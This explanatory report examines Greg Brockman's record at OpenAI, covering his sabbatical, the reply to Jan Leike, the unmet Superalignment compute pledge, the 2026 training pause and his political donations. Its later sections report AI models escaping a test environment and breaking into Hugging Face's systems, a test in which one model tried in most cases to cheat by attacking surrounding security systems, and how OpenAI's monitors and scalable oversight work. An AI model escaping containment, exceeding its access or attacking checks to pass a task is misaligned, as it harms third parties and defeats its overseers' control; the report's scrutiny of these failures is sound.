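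This is more candid than anything he posted at the time, and it fits what Murati and Sutskever described. It also makes the crisis sound like a falling-out among colleagues, with nobody in particular to blame. Toner charged that the directors couldn't trust what the chief executive told them, and a board in that position can't do its job however well everyone gets along. Brockman didn't address that charge or the complaints about himself in the interview.

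### The sabbatical

In early August 2024 Brockman announced on X that he was taking a sabbatical "through end of year". The only reason he gave was rest: "First time to relax since cofounding OpenAI nine years ago". *OpenAI is suffering an exodus of senior talent* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024) reported the sabbatical alongside the departures of Peter Deng, a product executive, and John Schulman, another co-founder.

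Schulman announced on the same day that he was leaving for Anthropic. He wrote that he wanted to focus more on alignment and return to hands-on technical work, and that he was confident OpenAI would thrive without him. Sutskever and Jan Leike had left in May. Schulman's departure left only three of the 11 founders at OpenAI, including Brockman.

Brockman had resigned in support of Altman nine months before the sabbatical, and he said he would return from it, so speculation on social media that Altman was driving staff away doesn't explain his leave well. The reported complaints about Brockman's conduct suggest that some colleagues may have wanted him to step back for a while, though this is also only an inference. Nine years at a start-up would be enough to explain a long break.

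He returned about seven weeks early. On 12 November 2024 he posted, "longest vacation of my life complete. back to building @OpenAI." Bloomberg's *OpenAI Co-Founder Returns to Startup After Monthslong Leave* (2024) first reported his return. He and Altman had been working on a new role for him that would focus on major technical challenges, according to Bloomberg, as cited in ARY News' *OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman returns to ChatGPT maker*. His post didn't mention the role or why he had returned early.

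While Brockman was away, Murati announced her departure in late September, and two senior research leaders, Bob McGrew and Barret Zoph, did the same that day, according to CNBC's *OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman returns after three months of leave*. The timing alone is weak evidence that Murati's exit was connected to Brockman's return six weeks later, though her reported comments about him make a link seem plausible.

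Stratechery's interviewer asked Brockman in 2026 whether his sabbatical had anything to do with the events of November 2023. He talked about the tensions of 2023 but did not answer the part about the sabbatical.

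## How did he and Altman answer Jan Leike in May 2024, and what has OpenAI done since?

Jan Leike and Sutskever led OpenAI's Superalignment team, which the company set up in July 2023 to find ways for people to control AI systems smarter than themselves. Both resigned in the same week of May 2024. OpenAI then disbanded the team and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members within the company.

Leike explained his resignation on X on 17 May. His best-known charge was that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* quotes two more specific complaints. He said his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute", which made its research increasingly difficult. He also wanted OpenAI to put much more effort into preparing for the next generations of models, including their security and monitoring,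 and feared it wasn't "on a trajectory to get there".

Leike said he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities, until they reached a "breaking point" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*).

Altman first replied in a short post that Leike was "right we have a lot more to do". Brockman posted a longer answer on @gdb on 18 May, signed "Sam and Greg". A programming forum has both posts in full under the title *Sam and Greg's response to OpenAI Safety researcher claims*.

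### Three claims about OpenAI's record

Brockman and Altman thanked Leike and then defended OpenAI's record. They began with public awareness, saying the company had shown what larger models could do, called for international governance of AGI "before such calls were popular", and helped develop ways of testing AI for catastrophic risks.

Brockman had raised AGI's risks early. techyes' *Openai president greg brockman trump super pac*, a copy of an article from The Verge, quotes a 2019 blog post he co-wrote, which argued for addressing AGI's safety and policy risks "before it is created". But Leike's complaint was about how OpenAI divided its own staff and chips, and public warnings don't answer that complaint.

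They next claimed that OpenAI had laid the foundations for releasing powerful systems safely, citing GPT-4 and later improvements in the model's behaviour and in detecting abuse. Brockman told Stratechery that OpenAI waited six months between finishing GPT-4 and launching it in March 2023, which supports the claim. But daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent* summarises a New Yorker investigation in which board members found GPT-4's internal safety reviews incomplete. Leike, however, was mainly worried about the models that would come after GPT-4.

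Their third claim answered Leike more directly. "The future is going to be harder than the past," they wrote, so OpenAI had to keep strengthening its safety work "to match the stakes of each new model". OpenAI had adopted its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 to organise this work.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, as revised in April 2025, ties safeguards to measured levels of dangerous capability in areas such as biology and cyberattacks. The company may not release a model that reaches the "High" level until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. At the "Critical" level, it must also have safeguards in place during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, OpenAI's leaders can accept or reject them, and a committee of the board oversees the leaders' decisions.

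The framework is a serious answer to the charge that OpenAI wasn't preparing for the next models. But it sets rules for what must happen before a model goes further, not for how much compute safety researchers should get. OpenAI could follow every rule in it and still leave a team like Leike's without enough compute.

### What they expected next

Brockman and Altman predicted that people would increasingly use systems that combine several models with tools and "take actions on their behalf". That was a good forecast of the agents OpenAI now sells. They said making such systems safe would take "an enormous amount of foundational work", including care about what they are connected to during training and solutions to the problem of "scalable oversight".

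Scalable oversight means supervising AI whose work people can't reliably check by themselves. Suppose a model writes a 100,000-line program and a careful reviewer can read 300 lines an hour. Reading it all would take more than eight working weeks. If a second model picks out 20 suspicious passages of 30 lines each, the reviewer can check those in two hours.

The reviewer now depends on the second model. If both models can't detect the same kind of error, the reviewer will miss it too. Engineers can plant known errors and count how many the second model finds, but this only measures how well it finds errors that people have thought of.

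Leike's team worked on a closely related problem, how people can supervise AI smarter than themselves. In December 2023 it published experiments that approximated this by having a weaker model supervise a stronger one.

Brockman and Altman's most concrete promise was to accept delays. They weren't sure when OpenAI would reach its "safety bar for releases", and wrote that "it's ok if that pushes out release timelines". They also promised "rigorous testing" and "world-class security". They admitted there was "no proven playbook" for reaching AGI and said evidence from real systems would help guide them.

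### The missing 20%

Brockman and Altman didn't mention compute, the dissolution of the team or the long disagreement that Leike described. The omission of compute matters most because OpenAI had publicly committed "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" when it announced the Superalignment team.

Three days after the statement, Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported that the team had never received anything close to 20%. About half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told him that executives routinely refused its requests for extra GPUs. Most said the shortage had worsened after the November 2023 crisis, when Sutskever stopped working at OpenAI and the team lost its most influential advocate. One said the problem had existed from the start.

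These sources were anonymous, but they agreed with Leike on the central point. OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's request for comment. The New Yorker later put the team's share at 1–2% of compute, according to daily.dev's summary. Some of the same people may have spoken to both publications.

The pledge was also vague. One of Kahn's sources said nobody told the team whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or very little until the fourth year. If it meant the last, OpenAI hadn't yet broken its promise in May 2024. But it had just disbanded the team that was supposed to use the chips, so the promise would have been hard to keep whatever it meant.

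The pledge was also less generous than it sounded, because 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023 was a fixed amount that didn't grow as OpenAI added more. If we take Epoch AI's estimate for the end of 2023 as a rough base, the pledge comes to about 20,000 chips, which would have been 5% of OpenAI's total a year later.

OpenAI's leaders may have had sensible reasons for refusing some of the requests, because every team wanted more chips. Brockman and Altman could have said so, or explained how they interpreted the pledge. They did neither, so they answered Leike's general criticism but not the one that was easiest to check.

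That month, the news site Vox also reported that OpenAI's exit agreements allowed the company to take back vested shares from former employees who criticised it. Altman said he hadn't known about the clause and that OpenAI had never enforced it. Silicon Republic quotes him admitting that it "should never have been" in any document. The clause gave people a strong reason to stay quiet, so the small number of public critics in May 2024 doesn't show that most departing staff disagreed with Leike.

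Ten days after the statement, OpenAI created a Safety and Security Committee and gave it 90 days to review the company's safeguards, according to Fortune (2024). By late August, Fortune (2024) had listed eight more departures, including Schulman's.

### The slowdown of 2026

The promise about delay was tested hardest in the summer of 2026. In July, OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts much of the world's open-source AI. OpenAI was also finding that Astra, which had no part in the incident, was much better at cyberattacks than earlier models.

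The framework's Critical level in cybersecurity covers a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. It also covers one that can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets from nothing more than a general goal. OpenAI announced its response in stages:

- On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra. It paused internal work on the model that didn't yet meet stricter security rules.
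- On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models. In this kind of training, a model attempts tasks and learns from the scores it receives. The largest planned run was still on hold.
- On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating, the first for any of the company's models. OpenAI had restarted the large run on 28 August but was still holding back some smaller experiments.

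Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that the company had never before paused AI development over safety concerns. The pause is good evidence that Brockman and Altman meant what they wrote about delay, because OpenAI was competing hard with Anthropic at the time and its leaders could have rejected safety advice. They accepted what the company called "great cost and delays to frontier research".

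Smaller training runs and work on customer products continued during the pause, though, and OpenAI announced Astra in September, so the pause probably delayed its release by only weeks. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", but *Path to Astra* places part of the slowdown, the two-week pause, after that incident and describes it as time to strengthen the training systems.

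The new safeguards include a practical form of scalable oversight. Simple detectors monitor a model as it works and pass anything suspicious to more powerful AI investigators. If the investigators find a likely serious violation, they alert staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

OpenAI estimates that this monitoring adds about 20% to the compute used by the work it covers. This figure is not comparable to the 20% in the Superalignment pledge, because it is measured against the monitored work alone. If that work took up a tenth of OpenAI's compute, for example, monitoring would use only 2% of the total.

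### "We underestimated"

The incident is hard to reconcile with the promises about testing and security. In 2024 Brockman and Altman had specifically mentioned taking care over what AI systems are "connected to as they train". Two years later, OpenAI acknowledged that it had focused its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and hadn't covered every model that was using tools.

Brockman's first public remarks were rather vague. At a round table with journalists in July, he called the incident "indicative of just the moment that we're in" and talked about how useful the models could be to defenders. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI President says rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that some people suspected a publicity stunt but found no evidence of one.

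Brockman was much plainer on his blog in mid-August. In *The Defender's Window*, he wrote that "we underestimated the real-world cyber capabilities of our AI models" and that OpenAI was strengthening its safety requirements as a result. Most of the essay is practical advice to other companies on using AI to find and fix their weaknesses. It also promotes OpenAI's security products, though he tells readers to consider competitors too.

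He didn't explain why the company underestimated its own models. Epoch AI said in July that it had already expected leading models to be capable of such an attack, based on expert assessments and cybersecurity tests. If outsiders could foresee this, either OpenAI's own tests were too weak or people there didn't act on the results, and these failures need different remedies.

Stratechery's interviewer told Brockman in September that OpenAI hadn't seemed particularly concerned about cybersecurity before the incident. Brockman replied that the test had run inside a sandbox, an environment meant to isolate a program. He added that OpenAI had begun giving vetted defenders special access in February, and that some of its best engineers had built a far more secure sandbox early in the year.

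He also argued that less capable models would have found fewer of OpenAI's weaknesses, though he conceded that "a couple of months ago could have also been the time" to start. Since then, OpenAI had moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work and used Astra to search its systems for flaws.

The early work on a better sandbox shows that Brockman and his colleagues anticipated the danger, but he didn't say whether the test that went wrong had used that sandbox. The argument about weaker models isn't very convincing here, because models that could break out of the test environment could also have helped OpenAI find weaknesses in it beforehand.

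OpenAI has since published evidence of improvement from a test it built, in which a model facing very hard tasks could cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of cases, while Astra never did. This partly supports Brockman's description of Astra as OpenAI's most aligned model. It doesn't rule out risk, because even no attempts in 100 tests would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 3%, and a model may behave differently outside a test.

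Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, called OpenAI's written reply to his questions "insufficient" because the company hadn't released its logs. The reply had pointed him to a technical presentation and to assessments by two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, so OpenAI had allowed some independent scrutiny.

### Who is in charge of safety?

Reports that OpenAI's security team has answered to Brockman since March 2026 are plausible but hard to confirm. In *OpenAI CEO Shifts Responsibilities*, The Information reported that Altman had given up direct oversight of safety and security to focus on raising money and building data centres. Brockman has since acted as the company's main public voice on security. That fits the reports, but a president would probably take this role after such an incident whoever the security team reported to.

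According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*, in July 2026 OpenAI merged safety and research under one executive, Mia Glaese, and its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, left.

In August, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of July. OpenAI denied this. A spokesperson told The Next Web (*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026) that the leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times and OpenAI agree that senior staff in separate teams now handle the different risks, so much of the dispute is about whether these staff still count as one team.

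Leike told the Financial Times that OpenAI was again neglecting safety for shiny products. There is a reasonable case for having specialists work beside the engineers, because they may notice problems sooner and get them fixed more easily. OpenAI also slowed Astra down after the change, so it can still act on a warning. The danger is that people responsible for shipping a model will find it harder to stop its release, and that nobody will look at all the risks together.

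### The political donations

Brockman and Altman had also promised to keep working with governments on safety. On December 31, 2025, Brockman posted on X that he and his wife Anna had "started getting involved politically" that year. He wrote that their contributions supported constructive dialogue between government and the technology industry, as well as policies that advance American innovation.

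One recipient was MAGA Inc., the super PAC that supports President Trump. Bloomberg Government's *Schwarzman, OpenAI’s Brockman Boost $102 Million Trump War Chest* (2026) reported a gift of $25 million, almost a quarter of what the group raised in the second half of 2025. Everything-PR's *Does ChatGPT Donate to Trump?* (2026), citing federal filings, reported that each of the Brockmans gave half of it, $12.5 million, on 12 September.

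The other was Leading the Future, which Brockman helped launch in 2025 with the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. It supports candidates who favour lighter regulation of AI. The couple had promised it $50 million. The Brennan Center, a policy institute that tracks political money, noted that they had never given nearly that much before.

The Brockmans gave MAGA Inc. and Leading the Future about $50 million in all, though some reports give higher totals. Fortune (2026) reports that each of them gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., and treats the whole $50 million for Leading the Future as paid. The filings don't support this. Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026) found that Leading the Future had raised $50.8 million by the end of 2025, including $25 million from Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. In June 2026 Brockman told staff, "We've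 donated $25m so far".

Brockman has said he donated to Leading the Future in a personal capacity, according to The Wall Street Journal, as relayed by Stan, and OpenAI has said the same. Nobody has shown that company money was involved. But most of his fortune is his stake in OpenAI, whose business depends on how governments regulate AI, so his private and professional interests are hard to separate. Some employees saw the donation as an attempt by the company's leaders to block regulation, and staff gave more than $200,000 to a rival super PAC.

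The second $25 million never arrived. In the same June Slack message, Brockman told staff he had "no plans to donate more at this time". He felt "terrible" that the group kept reflecting on the company and distracting people there. Lovely (2026), in *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down*, attributes the decision to pressure from staff. Brockman didn't announce it on X, and the public learned of it from The New York Times at the end of September.

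He didn't tell staff that he had changed his mind about regulation, though he had said in a May interview that he disagreed with some of the group's spending. He wrote the message before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, so the disclosure can't explain his decision.

In October, critics accused him of hypocrisy. The Business Index's *OpenAI's Greg Brockman Wants AI Safeguards Yet His $25 Million Backs Candidates* (2026) contrasted his donation with an AI safety accord he had just signed. The signatories agreed to independent audits and to preventing AI from gaining unintended access to computer systems, according to *OpenAI總裁捐2500萬美元挺反監管陣營 安全承諾遭質疑*, from the Taiwanese financial site 鉅亨網.

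The two positions can be consistent, since someone may want strong national rules and still oppose a different set in every state. OpenAI is also backing two bipartisan bills that would require independent audits. But Yildirim (2026) reported in *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* that Leading the Future also campaigned against Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who wants stricter AI regulation. Bores was running for Congress, where he would have worked on national rules.

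The MAGA Inc. gift is harder to connect with any particular policy. Forlini reported that many people saw it as an attempt to win Trump's favour, and the administration has considerable power over AI companies. It effectively forced Anthropic to withdraw its Fable model for most of June 2026, and Brockman said OpenAI had to work "very closely" with officials before releasing GPT-5.6 in July. OpenAI would have had to do that even if he hadn't donated, and there is no public evidence that the gift led to better treatment for the company.
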